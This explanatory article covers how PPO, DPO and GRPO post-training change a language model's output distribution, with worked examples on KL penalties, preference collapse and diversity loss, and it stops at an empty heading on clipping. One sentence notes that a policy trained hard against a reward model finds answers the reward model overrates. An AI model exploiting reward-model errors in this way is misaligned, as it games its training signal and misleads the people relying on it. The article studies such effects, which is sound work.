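# How PPO, DPO and GRPO change a language model's output distribution

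## What is a language model's output distribution, and what does post-training do to it?

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. For any prompt, it gives every possible answer a probability, and these probabilities make up its output distribution. The same prompt can produce different answers because each answer is drawn from this distribution. Developers first shape the distribution by pretraining the network to predict trillions of words from web pages, books and code. They then reshape it by post-training, the later stages that turn a predictor of web text into an assistant. Developers do much of post-training with three algorithms: proximal policy optimization (PPO), direct preference optimization (DPO) and group relative policy optimization (GRPO). Each uses its own rule to raise the probability of some answers, which lowers the probability of others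 because probabilities sum to one.

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates the effect of post-training with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, which has only been pretrained, continues with George W. Bush and then moves on to the governor of Florida, John McCain and calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI built on Llama 3.1, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops. Both continuations contain the correct answer, but post-training has changed which text is likely to surround it.

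### From logits to whole answers

The model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the prompt and whatever text follows it so far, the network computes one number for every token in the vocabulary, the token's logit. A logit can be any real number. The softmax function turns logits z into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

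p(i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose the prompt is "The capital of Australia is" and the only possible next tokens are Canberra, Sydney and Melbourne, with logits 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials of the logits are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to all three logits leaves them unchanged.

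Software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again. Users can adjust the draw with a temperature T, which divides every logit before the softmax. At T = 0.5 the three probabilities become 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, and at T = 2 they become 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. As T approaches zero, the top token's probability approaches 1. Temperature never changes the ranking of the tokens, so if Sydney had the highest logit, lowering the temperature would make that mistake more frequent. Training can change the ranking because it changes the logits themselves.

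The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, write it for a prompt x and an answer y of n tokens as

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

where π is the policy, a term from reinforcement learning for the model seen as a distribution over outputs. The product makes long answers very improbable one by one. An answer of 200 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a probability of about 7 in ten billion. It also magnifies small changes: if training lifts each of those tokens from 0.90 to 0.92, the whole answer becomes about 80 times as likely. Practitioners therefore work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum.

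### Entropy, KL divergence, pass@k and calibration

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is:

H = −Σ p(i) log p(i)

The distribution over the three cities has an entropy of 0.83, using natural logarithms, and this falls to 0.44 at T = 0.5. With three options, entropy ranges from zero, when one is certain, to 1.10, when all are equally likely. Nobody can list every possible answer to a prompt, so experimenters often average the next-token entropy along sampled answers instead. This average only roughly measures how much the answers vary in meaning, because two answers can make the same point in quite different words.

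The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution P lies from another, Q:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(i) log [P(i) / Q(i)]

KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. Suppose a reference model, the frozen copy of the model from which training started, gives two answers a probability of 0.5 each, and the trained policy gives them 0.9 and 0.1. Then KL(policy ‖ reference) is 0.37 and KL(reference ‖ policy) is 0.51. If the policy moves to 0.999 and 0.001, the first rises to 0.69 and the second to 2.76. As the second answer's probability approaches zero, KL(policy ‖ reference) approaches log 2, or about 0.693, while KL(reference ‖ policy) grows without limit. Preference training usually penalizes KL(policy ‖ reference), so the penalty for giving up one of two equally likely answers is bounded.

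For tasks with a right answer, researchers often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each independent sample is right with probability p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that answers each of two problems correctly with probability 0.3 has an average pass@1 of 0.30 and pass@10 of 0.97. A model with probability 0.9 on the first problem and 0 on the second has an average pass@1 of 0.45 and pass@10 of 0.50. The second model is therefore better for a user who takes one answer, but the first is better for a user who can check ten.

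A model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. If a model assigns a probability of 0.9 to each of 100 multiple-choice answers and 70 of them are correct, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points. Confidence can also mean a figure the model writes in its answer, such as "90% sure". That figure is itself sampled text, so it doesn't have to match the probability the model assigns to the answer.

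### The stages of training

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) set the pattern for post-training with InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that follows instructions. The researchers began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), training GPT-3 to imitate good answers that about 40 contractors wrote for about 13,000 prompts. Next, the contractors ranked four to nine model outputs for each of 33,000 prompts, and the researchers used the rankings to train a reward model, a network that scores an answer to a given prompt. Finally, they used PPO to train the SFT model to produce high-scoring answers on 31,000 further prompts, which needed no human labels. The combination of the last two steps is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

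Later recipes add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the answer. Tülu 3 used roughly a million examples for SFT, a million preference pairs and then, by Lambert's count, only about 10,000 prompts with checkable answers. This order is conventional, but developers depart from it. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes the Chinese company DeepSeek's reasoning model, reports a small first round of SFT on thousands of examples, followed by reinforcement learning. A second round of SFT then included filtered samples from the model, and more reinforcement learning followed, aimed partly at helpfulness and harmlessness. By 2026 several developers were training separate specialists with SFT and reinforcement learning and merging their skills into one model. Because a released model has been trained with several methods, tracing an effect to one of them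 requires comparing the model just before and just after that stage.

The two sources of signal fail in different ways. A checker gives a simple score. When DeepSeek trained on mathematics and code, a correct answer earned 1 and any other answer 0, according to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*. Human comparisons cover tasks that no program can mark, but they are noisy. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and Ouyang and colleagues found that reward models predicted the choices of labelers outside their training data with 69.6% accuracy. A policy trained hard against a reward model can find answers that the model overrates. Lambert (2026), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, identifies this over-optimization as the main difficulty of RLHF, and generalization to other tasks as the main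 difficulty of RLVR.

### How comparisons become scores

A labeler's ranking contains no numbers, so the reward model needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The standard rule is the Bradley-Terry model. If answers A and B to prompt x have rewards r(x, A) and r(x, B), the probability that a labeler prefers A is

P(A ≻ B | x) = exp r(x, A) / [exp r(x, A) + exp r(x, B)] = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

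where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function. This is a softmax over two rewards. Equal rewards give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. As with logits, only the difference counts, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary; Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores until the labelers' own demonstrations averaged zero.

Fitting the reward model adjusts its scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The loss for each pair is −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)). This loss is 0.31 when the preferred answer scores 1 point higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 when it scores 1 point lower.

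A 73% preference probability for A can mean that every labeler leans slightly towards A, or that 73% of labelers firmly want A and the rest firmly want B. Bradley-Terry gives both cases the same reward gap, so training the policy on those rewards treats a slightly better answer the same as one that suits the majority's taste.

### Matching a distribution and seeking a high score

Pretraining and SFT share one loss, the log loss: minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the text in the dataset. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, set it beside the objective of reinforcement learning:

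SFT: minimize the average of −log π(y | x) over prompts and answers from the dataset

RL: maximize the average of r(x, y) over answers that π itself generates

Suppose that 70% of the texts in a dataset complete a prompt with A and 30% with B. A model that gives A and B probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 has an average log loss of 0.61. A model that gives them 0.99 and 0.01 has an average log loss of 1.39, because its loss on each text with B is 4.6. The average is lowest at 0.7 and 0.3 because it equals the entropy of the data plus KL(data ‖ model), and the KL term is zero only when the two distributions match.

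If we replace the dataset with a reward of 1 for A and 0 for B, the average reward equals the probability of A. A model that answers A 99% of the time therefore scores higher than one that does so 70% of the time, and a model that always answers A scores highest. Always answering A is still the best policy when the rewards are 1.00 for A and 0.99 for B, because any chance of answering B lowers the average. If the two rewards are equal, every split between A and B gets the same average, so the objective neither rewards nor penalizes variety.

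Rewarding correct answers can also make a model less calibrated. In a class of questions where A is right 70% of the time and B 30%, and nothing in the prompt tells the cases apart, a model that gives A and B those probabilities is calibrated. But if it samples its answers, it is right only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time, while a model that always answers A is right 70% of the time. The reward therefore favors a policy that puts all its probability on A, even though A is wrong 30% of the time.

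Developers often want this departure from matching. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) give the example that a model should be aware of a misconception held by half of all people, but should not assert it in half of its answers. The case is weaker for a poem or a contested question, where several answers may deserve to stay likely. The common remedy is to subtract a KL penalty with weight β from the reward. Rafailov and colleagues credit this penalty with preserving diversity and keeping the policy where the reward model is accurate. The optimum is then a tilted distribution, with the reference model's probabilities reweighted by exp(reward/β), rather than a single answer.

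SFT and reinforcement learning also differ in which answers they reinforce. Jiang and colleagues show that SFT can be rewritten as reinforcement learning with a reward of 1/π(y | x) for the answer in the dataset and zero for every other answer. A dataset answer with probability 0.01 would receive a reward of 100 each time the policy sampled it, which exactly offsets how rarely that happens. Ordinary rewards don't include this correction, so a good answer that the policy almost never produces is almost never reinforced.

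### Where DPO belongs, and a short history

In reinforcement learning in the strict sense, a policy produces outputs, receives rewards for them and learns from the result. PPO and GRPO do this on-policy, which means they learn from answers that the current model, or a very recent version of it, has just sampled. DPO in its standard form is offline. Like SFT, it trains on ready-made answers, in this case a fixed set of preferred and rejected ones, and does no sampling during training. It minimizes a loss much like the reward model's. Rafailov and colleagues call it "RL-free", and *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) likens it to supervised learning. It belongs beside PPO and GRPO because its loss is derived from the same objective that PPO is used to maximize in RLHF, reward minus a KL penalty. Lambert's *Lecture 6* describes DPO as collapsing reward modeling and reinforcement learning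 into one step.

These methods are recent. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, tested PPO on simulated robots and Atari games, and the robots' policies were networks with two hidden layers of 64 units. InstructGPT made PPO the standard tool for language models in 2022, when labelers preferred the outputs of its 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. ChatGPT followed, trained with nearly the same method. DPO appeared in May 2023. According to Lambert, it produced no influential models until that autumn, after developers had found that it needed a lower learning rate. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO, which drops the extra network that PPO uses to estimate expected reward and instead compares each answer with the average for a group of answers to the same question. Tülu 3 gave RLVR its name later that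 year, and DeepSeek-R1 made it famous in January 2025. Reinforcement learning for R1 took 147,000 GPU hours, about 5% of the GPU hours used to pretrain its base model. Lambert reports that developers have since greatly increased the computing power they use for post-training.

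## Which distribution is optimal under a reward and a KL penalty?

GRPO in its original form shares the objective behind DPO and PPO in RLHF, reward minus a KL penalty. For a single prompt it is

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β KL(π ‖ ref)

where the sum runs over all possible answers y, ref stands for the reference model and the weight β is positive. A perfect algorithm would reach the policy with the highest J. That policy has an exact formula, which makes it possible to separate what the objective asks for from what an algorithm adds.

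### Deriving the tilted distribution

Written out, with Z as the number that makes the probabilities sum to one, the tilted distribution is

p(y) = ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, with Z = Σ ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)

To see that it is the optimum, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

r(y) = β [log p(y) − log ref(y) + log Z]

Now substitute this into J. The KL penalty contributes −β log π(y) + β log ref(y) for each answer, so the two terms in log ref(y) cancel, and what remains is

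J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ p)

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so J reaches its maximum, β log Z, when π equals p.

The identity holds for every policy, not just the best one. Dymetman (2026) points out in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that it therefore applies even when a network can't represent p exactly. Maximizing J over the policies the network can represent is the same as minimizing KL(π ‖ p) over them. KL(π ‖ p), with the trained policy first, is called the reverse KL, and KL(p ‖ π) is the forward KL.

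The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the likelihood. Adding a constant to every reward does not change the optimal distribution, because the constant cancels when we divide by Z. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, so a value of β means little unless we also know the scale of the rewards.

### A worked example

Suppose a question has four possible answers, A to D, with reference probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. Only A is wrong, so it earns a reward of 0 and the others earn 1. At β = 0.5, the tilt multiplies the probability of each right answer by e², or 7.39, and leaves A's unchanged. The four weights are then 0.50, 2.22, 1.11 and 0.37, and dividing by their sum, 4.19, gives probabilities of 0.12, 0.53, 0.26 and 0.09.

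| β | A (wrong) | B | C | D | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 1.14 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 1.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 1.16 |
| 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.97 |
| Approaching 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

Entropy rises before it falls, because the reward first moves probability away from a dominant wrong answer. The optimal distribution under a reward and a KL penalty can therefore be more varied than the reference model's.

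At β = 0.5, the reference model has a J of 0.50, since it is right half the time and incurs no penalty. A policy that always answers B is right every time, but its penalty is 0.60, so its J is 0.40, lower than the reference model's. The tilted distribution has a J of 0.72.

The sum Z is quick to compute for four answers, but for a language model it runs over every possible text and can't be computed. Training therefore has to approach the tilted distribution through samples or through comparisons in which Z cancels, as in DPO.

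### Two answers at a time

Dividing the formula for one answer by the formula for another also removes Z. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, build their analysis of diversity on the result:

log [p(y₁) / p(y₂)] = log [ref(y₁) / ref(y₂)] + [r(y₁) − r(y₂)] / β

If two answers earn the same reward, the last term is zero and the ratio of their probabilities is the same as under the reference model. In the worked example, the probabilities of B, C and D are in the ratio 6 to 3 to 1 in every row of the table. Lowering β moves probability from wrong answers to right ones, but it doesn't change the ratio between a rare right answer and a common one. If one valid proof is 1,000 times as likely as another under the reference model, it is also 1,000 times as likely under the optimal distribution.

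Even a small difference in reward changes the ratio exponentially. Suppose a grader gives C a reward of 1.1 and B a reward of 1, perhaps because C is neater, and B starts out twice as likely as C. At β = 0.14 the two become about equally likely, at β = 0.05 C is 3.7 times as likely as B, and at β = 0.01 C is about 11,000 times as likely. At β = 0.001, a value that GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, if two answers start out equally likely and their rewards differ by 0.1, one becomes e¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7 × 10⁴³, times as likely as the other. Reward differences have the same exponential effect when an entropy bonus replaces the KL penalty.

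The predicted crossing point, where β equals the reward gap divided by the gap in log reference probability, can be tested. In one simulation by GX-Chen and colleagues, a common answer earned a reward of 0.75 and a rarer one earned 1.0, and the predicted crossing was at β = 0.132. The trained policy switched from the common answer to the rarer one between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

Whether answers tie depends largely on the source of the reward. A program that marks answers right or wrong produces many exact ties, so the optimal distribution keeps the right answers in the same proportions as the reference model. A reward model almost never gives two answers identical scores, so a small β concentrates the optimal distribution on the highest-scoring answers, even when the differences in score are smaller than the reward model's errors.

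GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that loss of diversity is a natural consequence of solving the stated problem correctly. One of their experiments suggests this is only part of the explanation. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model from Alibaba, to produce a random integer, either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. Across several values of β and several random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing a single number. Most settled on 1, which was more likely under the starting model. But because the rewards were equal, the optimum would have kept the starting ratio between the two numbers, with 1 still more likely, whatever the value of β. Runs that settled on 2 had therefore moved away from the optimum, and this must have been caused by the sampling and the updates.

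### Preference collapse

The exponential effect has a particular consequence when the reward comes from people who disagree. Suppose 70% of labelers prefer answer X to answer Y and 30% prefer Y. A Bradley-Terry reward model that fits this split perfectly gives X a lead of log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. If X and Y are equally likely under the reference model, their ratio at the optimum is

p(X) / p(Y) = (0.7 / 0.3)^(1/β)

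At β = 1, the policy reproduces the 70 to 30 split. At β = 0.5, it gives X a probability of 84%, and at β = 0.1 the ratio is about 4,800 to 1. Even a 51% majority grows to 60% at β = 0.1 and to 98% at β = 0.01.

In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) use the term "preference collapse" for cases where the policy virtually disregards a minority preference. They stress that a better reward model would not prevent it, because the calculation above already assumes a perfect one.

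A larger β doesn't guarantee that the policy matches the labelers' preferences either. At β = 1, the optimal policy's odds of producing X rather than Y are the reference model's odds multiplied by the labelers' odds of preferring X. If the reference model produces X 99 times as often as Y, and 70% of labelers prefer Y, the optimal policy still produces X about 98% of the time. The policy matches the labelers only if β is 1 and the reference model is equally likely to produce either answer. Xiao and colleagues regard the second condition as practically impossible, because pretraining and SFT don't produce uniform distributions.

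Researchers sampled two answers to each prompt from Meta's open models Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B and compared their probabilities to see how lopsided real reference models are. In most pairs, the reference model gave one answer nearly all of the pair's probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. After standard RLHF at β = 1, the KL divergence between Llama-2-7B's pairwise preferences and the reward model's averaged 2.23. The divergence would be about the same if, on every prompt, the policy put all of the pair's probability on an answer to which the reward model gave 11%.

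These measurements probably overstate how far opinions collapse. A long answer is usually far less probable than a short one, regardless of what they say, and Xiao and colleagues suspect that differences in length explain the lopsided pairs. The same opinion can also be worded in thousands of ways, so to find out whether a minority view has disappeared, we would have to add up the probabilities of all the texts that express it.

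Whether a collapse does harm depends on the question. In an example from Xiao and colleagues, a restaurant chain choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish needs to know whether its customers divide 90 to 10 or 20 to 80. But when the minority view is a misconception, developers would welcome a ratio of 4,800 to 1 in favor of the majority view. A 70 to 30 split produces the same reward gap whether it reflects taste or error, so the formula treats both cases the same way.

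### Rewards of zero and one

Dymetman shows that without a KL penalty, the objective has no unique optimum when a program marks each answer right or wrong, because all right answers earn the same reward. In the worked example, a policy scores 1 if it always answers B, if it always answers D, or if it answers B, C and D with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

Any positive β breaks the tie. Let a be the reference model's probability of a right answer, and let p* be the reference model conditioned on correctness, which means the reference model with every wrong answer removed and the rest rescaled. For any policy q that is always right,

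KL(q ‖ ref) = KL(q ‖ p*) + log(1/a)

The second term is the same for every such policy, so the penalty is lowest when q equals p*. In the example, the penalty is 0.69 for p*, 1.20 for always answering B and 3.00 for always answering D. Dymetman proves that the tilted distribution approaches p* as β approaches zero, which is why the bottom row of the table is 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. In this ideal setting, weakening the penalty moves the optimal policy toward the reference model without its mistakes, rather than collapsing it onto one answer.

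p* is the only optimal policy when β is close to zero, but one of infinitely many when β is exactly zero. Its advantage shrinks as β approaches zero. In the example, p* beats always answering B by 0.51β, which is 0.05 at β = 0.1 but only 0.0005 at β = 0.001. At β = 0.001, keeping three right answers instead of one is worth as much as raising accuracy by 0.05 percentage points.

In the binary case, the tilt multiplies the odds of a right answer by exp(1/β), so accuracy at the optimum depends on both β and the reference model's accuracy. Dymetman suggests choosing a target accuracy first and calculating β from it. For a target of 90%, Dymetman calculates that β should be about 0.23 if the reference model is right 10% of the time and 0.45 if it is right half the time. A model that is already right 90% of the time needs no tilt.

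Real training can be far from the optimum. By the same arithmetic, at β = 0.01 the odds of success grow by a factor of 2.7 × 10⁴³, so the optimal policy would almost always solve a problem that the reference model solves once in 10²⁰ attempts. But an on-policy algorithm would need around 10²⁰ samples to get its first success.

### When the policy can't represent the optimum

So far the policy could take any shape. Dymetman argues that the picture changes when the network can't represent p*, a situation that statisticians call misspecification. There are reasons to expect it. To reproduce p* token by token, a model would have to set each next-token probability to

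p*(token | text so far) = ref(token | text so far) × (chance of ending up right after this token) / (chance of ending up right before it)

where both chances refer to the reference model continuing on its own. For a hard mathematics problem, this requires knowing at every step how promising each possible next step is. Memorizing a single right answer is far easier, since the model only has to give a high probability to one particular token at each position.

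If training can't reach p*, it must produce some other policy, and at small β the comparison between candidates depends almost entirely on accuracy. Dymetman illustrates this with two policies for a problem with three correct answers. One is correct 93% of the time and gives the three answers in the same proportions as the reference model. The other is correct 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single answer. The first policy has the higher J when β is above about 0.064, and the second does when β is below that.

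Dymetman then tests the argument on a model small enough for exact calculation. The outputs are strings of three digits, each 0, 1 or 2, and a string is correct if its first digit equals its last. Nine of the 27 strings are correct, and the reference model produces a correct string 35% of the time. The trained policy is a bigram model, in which each digit's probability depends only on the digit before it. Given the second digit, the third can't depend on the first, so the policy can't represent p*.

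At β = 0.5 the trained policy spread its probability over about 19 strings. At β = 0.2 it put 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222, which a bigram model can produce by copying the previous digit. At β = 0.1 it put 97% on 000 alone. At β = 0.01 its entropy was 0.04, compared with about 2.0 for p*.

As Dymetman points out, the bigram family contains policies much closer to p*, but the one with the lowest forward KL from p* is correct only 39% of the time, barely more than the reference model. High accuracy and broad coverage conflict in a model this limited, whatever the training objective.

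Misspecification explains why the policy lost most of the nine correct strings, but not why it collapsed from three strings to one. A bigram model can produce 000, 111 and 222 in the reference model's proportions. That policy is always correct and is closer to the reference model than one that produces only 000, so it has a higher J at every positive β. Gradient ascent must have failed to reach this better solution.

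Dymetman reports that training from the reference model at a small β also collapsed when the policy could represent p* exactly, because the steep early gain in accuracy moved the policy towards a single answer before it could get near p*. Starting from a policy already trained at a moderate β greatly reduced the collapse. Dymetman presents the argument about misspecification as a qualitative prediction, not a theorem, and it is an open question how closely a large transformer resembles the bigram model in this respect.

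### Does the reverse KL cause the collapse?

A common explanation for lost diversity is the direction of the KL divergence. Textbooks describe the reverse KL as mode-seeking and the forward KL as mass-covering. If we approximate a target that has two separate peaks with a single bell curve, minimizing the reverse KL places the curve on one peak, because it heavily penalizes probability where the target has almost none. Minimizing the forward KL stretches the curve over both peaks, because it heavily penalizes missing one. Dymetman cites 2025 work in which Li and colleagues identified the reverse KL as a primary cause of diversity collapse in RLVR and improved both pass@1 and pass@k by switching to other divergences.

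The textbook picture depends on the bell curve having only one peak. GX-Chen and colleagues show that a flexible model can match a target with two peaks by minimizing either divergence, since both are zero only at the target. The result then depends on the target's shape, and reversing the penalty doesn't necessarily make the target more diverse. With KL(ref ‖ π) as the penalty, the optimum is β ref(y) / (Λ − r(y)), where Λ is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. In the worked example at β = 0.5, this gives probabilities of 0.19, 0.49, 0.24 and 0.08, and the right answers are still in the ratio 6:3:1.

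Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) found in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* that removing the reverse KL penalty made a model lose more diversity, which suggests that the penalty is not the main cause of the loss. They trained a one-layer transformer to find paths through a network of 100 points, with a reward for each valid path. Without the penalty, the model kept losing diversity after it reached 100% accuracy on its training problems, even though all fully correct policies earn the same reward. With the penalty, it kept more of its diversity but was less accurate. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also concludes, from theory, that maximizing average reward creates the pressure to collapse and that the KL term only opposes it.

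The reverse KL can also help a model keep what it has already learned. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) describes a simulation of a policy with two peaks, one for old knowledge and one for a new task. Training with the forward KL until the policy had largely learned the new task reduced its overlap with the old peak by 0.12, while the reverse KL left the old peak mostly intact. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) reports that, in experiments on language models and robots, on-policy reinforcement learning tended towards solutions close to the starting model, whereas SFT could end up arbitrarily far away. This is compatible with the drift that Wang and colleagues observed, because a run can reach a fully correct policy near the reference model and then, if training continues without a penalty, drift among other policies that earn the same reward.

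The direction of the KL therefore matters most when the policy can't represent its target, as in the bigram model. Otherwise the diversity of the optimal distribution depends on β, the gaps between rewards, and the reference model's relative probabilities.

With a KL penalty, the optimal policy can still put nearly all its probability on one output. Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, prove that if the reference model gives every output a positive probability, so does the optimum, because multiplying a positive number by an exponential can't produce zero. They conclude that their model can't collapse to a deterministic policy, but the proof excludes only probabilities of exactly zero. They also note that the optimum concentrates on the highest-scoring outputs as the penalty weight approaches zero. An answer that is 2.7 × 10⁴³ times less likely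 than another still has a positive probability, yet it would almost certainly not appear in a trillion samples. Positive probability isn't evidence of diversity, since a softmax with finite logits never outputs an exact zero. Even the bigram policy that produced 000 more than 99% of the time gave all 27 strings some chance.

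## How does PPO change the probabilities?

Developers use PPO in RLHF to maximize reward minus a KL penalty, so a perfect run would end at the tilted distribution. PPO moves towards it over many iterations. In each iteration, it samples answers from the current policy, estimates which tokens led to more reward than expected, and adjusts the network's weights to make those tokens more likely. InstructGPT's training took 500 iterations of 512 answers each, enough to go through its 31,000 prompts about eight times.

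### From one score to a reward for every token

An iteration begins with the policy answering a batch of prompts. The reward model gives each finished answer a single score. The reference model then computes the probability it would have given to each token of the answer, and the token pays a charge that depends on how far the two models differ:

charge(t) = β [log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) − log ref(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)]

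According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), PPO usually adds the reward model's score at the end of the answer and spreads the KL penalty over the tokens. The token penalties for an answer add up to β log [π(y | x) / ref(y | x)]. Averaged over the policy's own samples, this sum is β KL(π ‖ ref), the penalty in the objective. If the policy gives a token a lower probability than the reference model does, that token's penalty is negative and acts as a small bonus.

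InstructGPT used a β of 0.02. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) reports 0.05 for most runs and 0.0325 for those with larger reward models. Early implementations adjusted β during training to hold the KL divergence near a target, but Lambert notes that most newer ones keep it fixed.

### Policy gradients and the value network

To increase the average reward, training needs its gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights raises it fastest. Since the gradient of π(y) equals π(y) times the gradient of log π(y),

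∇ Σ π(y) r(y) = Σ π(y) r(y) ∇ log π(y)

The right-hand side, called the policy gradient, is an average over answers that the policy generates, so we can estimate it from a batch of samples. Each sampled answer adds a term that raises the answer's log probability in proportion to its reward. That log probability is a sum over tokens, so every token in the answer contributes to the term.

The gradient estimate is noisy. If all rewards lie between 8 and 10, the update pushes strongly towards whichever answers happened to be sampled. Subtracting a baseline b from the reward can reduce this noise. If b doesn't depend on the sampled token, the average gradient stays the same, because the subtracted term Σ π(y) b ∇ log π(y) equals b ∇ Σ π(y), which is zero since the probabilities always sum to 1. A good baseline is the expected reward, and the reward minus this baseline is called the advantage.

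PPO learns its baseline with a second large model, the value network. From the prompt and the answer so far, this network predicts the remaining reward after subtracting KL penalties. Training reduces the squared error between these predictions and the rewards that followed. Ouyang and colleagues started InstructGPT's value network from the reward model's weights. They used 6 billion parameters for both, whatever the size of the policy, because 175-billion-parameter reward models trained less stably and would have greatly increased the compute PPO needed.

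The standard way to turn the predictions into advantages comes from Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*. It starts from the surprise at each token, which is the reward received plus the change in predicted future reward:

δₜ = rₜ + γ V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

Here sₜ is the text before token t, and γ is a discount on later rewards, which RLHF almost always sets to 1. The advantage is a weighted sum of this surprise and all the later ones:

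Aₜ = δₜ + (γλ) δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)² δₜ₊₂ + …

At γ = 1 and λ = 1, the sum reduces to the reward that followed minus the prediction V(sₜ). The gradient is then correct on average even if the value network is inaccurate, but varies a lot from sample to sample. At λ = 0, only the immediate surprise counts, so the gradient varies much less but is misleading when the predictions are wrong.

Suppose an answer has three tokens and a score of 1, with β = 0.1 and γ = 1:

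| Token | Log ratio to reference | Reward after charge | V before token | Advantage, λ = 0 | λ = 0.95 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.05 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| 2 | −0.2 | 0.02 | 0.60 | −0.28 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

After the second token, the predicted reward falls from 0.60 to 0.30, so training with λ = 0 would make that token less likely. Training with λ = 0.95 would make it more likely, because the complete answer received a high reward. λ = 0 works better here if the token was a poor choice that the third token made up for, and λ = 0.95 works better if the value network's predictions were wrong.

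### The update for a single token

The log probability of the sampled token a is its logit minus the logarithm of the softmax's denominator:

log p(a) = z(a) − log Σⱼ exp z(j)

Its derivative is 1 − p(a) with respect to the token's own logit and −p(i) with respect to the logit of any other token i. One step of size η, with advantage A, therefore makes these changes:

- sampled token: z(a) increases by η A (1 − p(a))
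- every other token: z(i) decreases by η A p(i)

If three tokens have probabilities 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, and the policy samples the first with an advantage of +1 and a step size of 0.5, the logits change by +0.15, −0.10 and −0.05. Multiplying the old probabilities by the exponentials of these changes gives 0.813, 0.181 and 0.095, and dividing by their sum, 1.089, gives new probabilities of about 0.75, 0.17 and 0.09. With an advantage of −1, all three logit changes would have the opposite sign.

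If the policy samples the third token instead, with the same advantage, the probabilities become 0.59, 0.22 and 0.19. A rare token gains far more from being sampled than a common one, but the policy samples it much less often.

These two effects don't cancel when several tokens are equally good. Suppose the first and third tokens earn a reward of 1 and the second earns 0. The expected reward is 0.80, so the advantages are +0.2, −0.8 and +0.2. Averaged over many samples, the logit of token i changes by η p(i) A(i) per step, which is +0.07, −0.08 and +0.01. The first token's logit rises seven times as much as the third's because the policy samples the first token seven times as often. The ratio of their probabilities rises from 7:1 to about 7.4:1, whereas the tilted distribution would keep it at 7:1.

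The KL penalty counteracts this. Once the first token's probability has risen more than the third's, relative to the reference model, the first token also gets a larger penalty, which lowers its advantage. The average update is zero only when reward minus penalty is the same for every token, and this condition defines the tilted distribution. Without the penalty, nothing restores the original ratio. Errors in the baseline add random drift. If the value network predicts too little reward, any sampled token gets a positive advantage and becomes more likely.

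The arithmetic treats the logits as if each could change independently. In a real network they all depend on shared weights, so an update for one token also changes probabilities in other contexts. PPO made early InstructGPT models worse at public reading comprehension tests such as SQuADv2 and DROP. Ouyang and colleagues reduced this decline by also training on pretraining text during PPO.

### What clipping does

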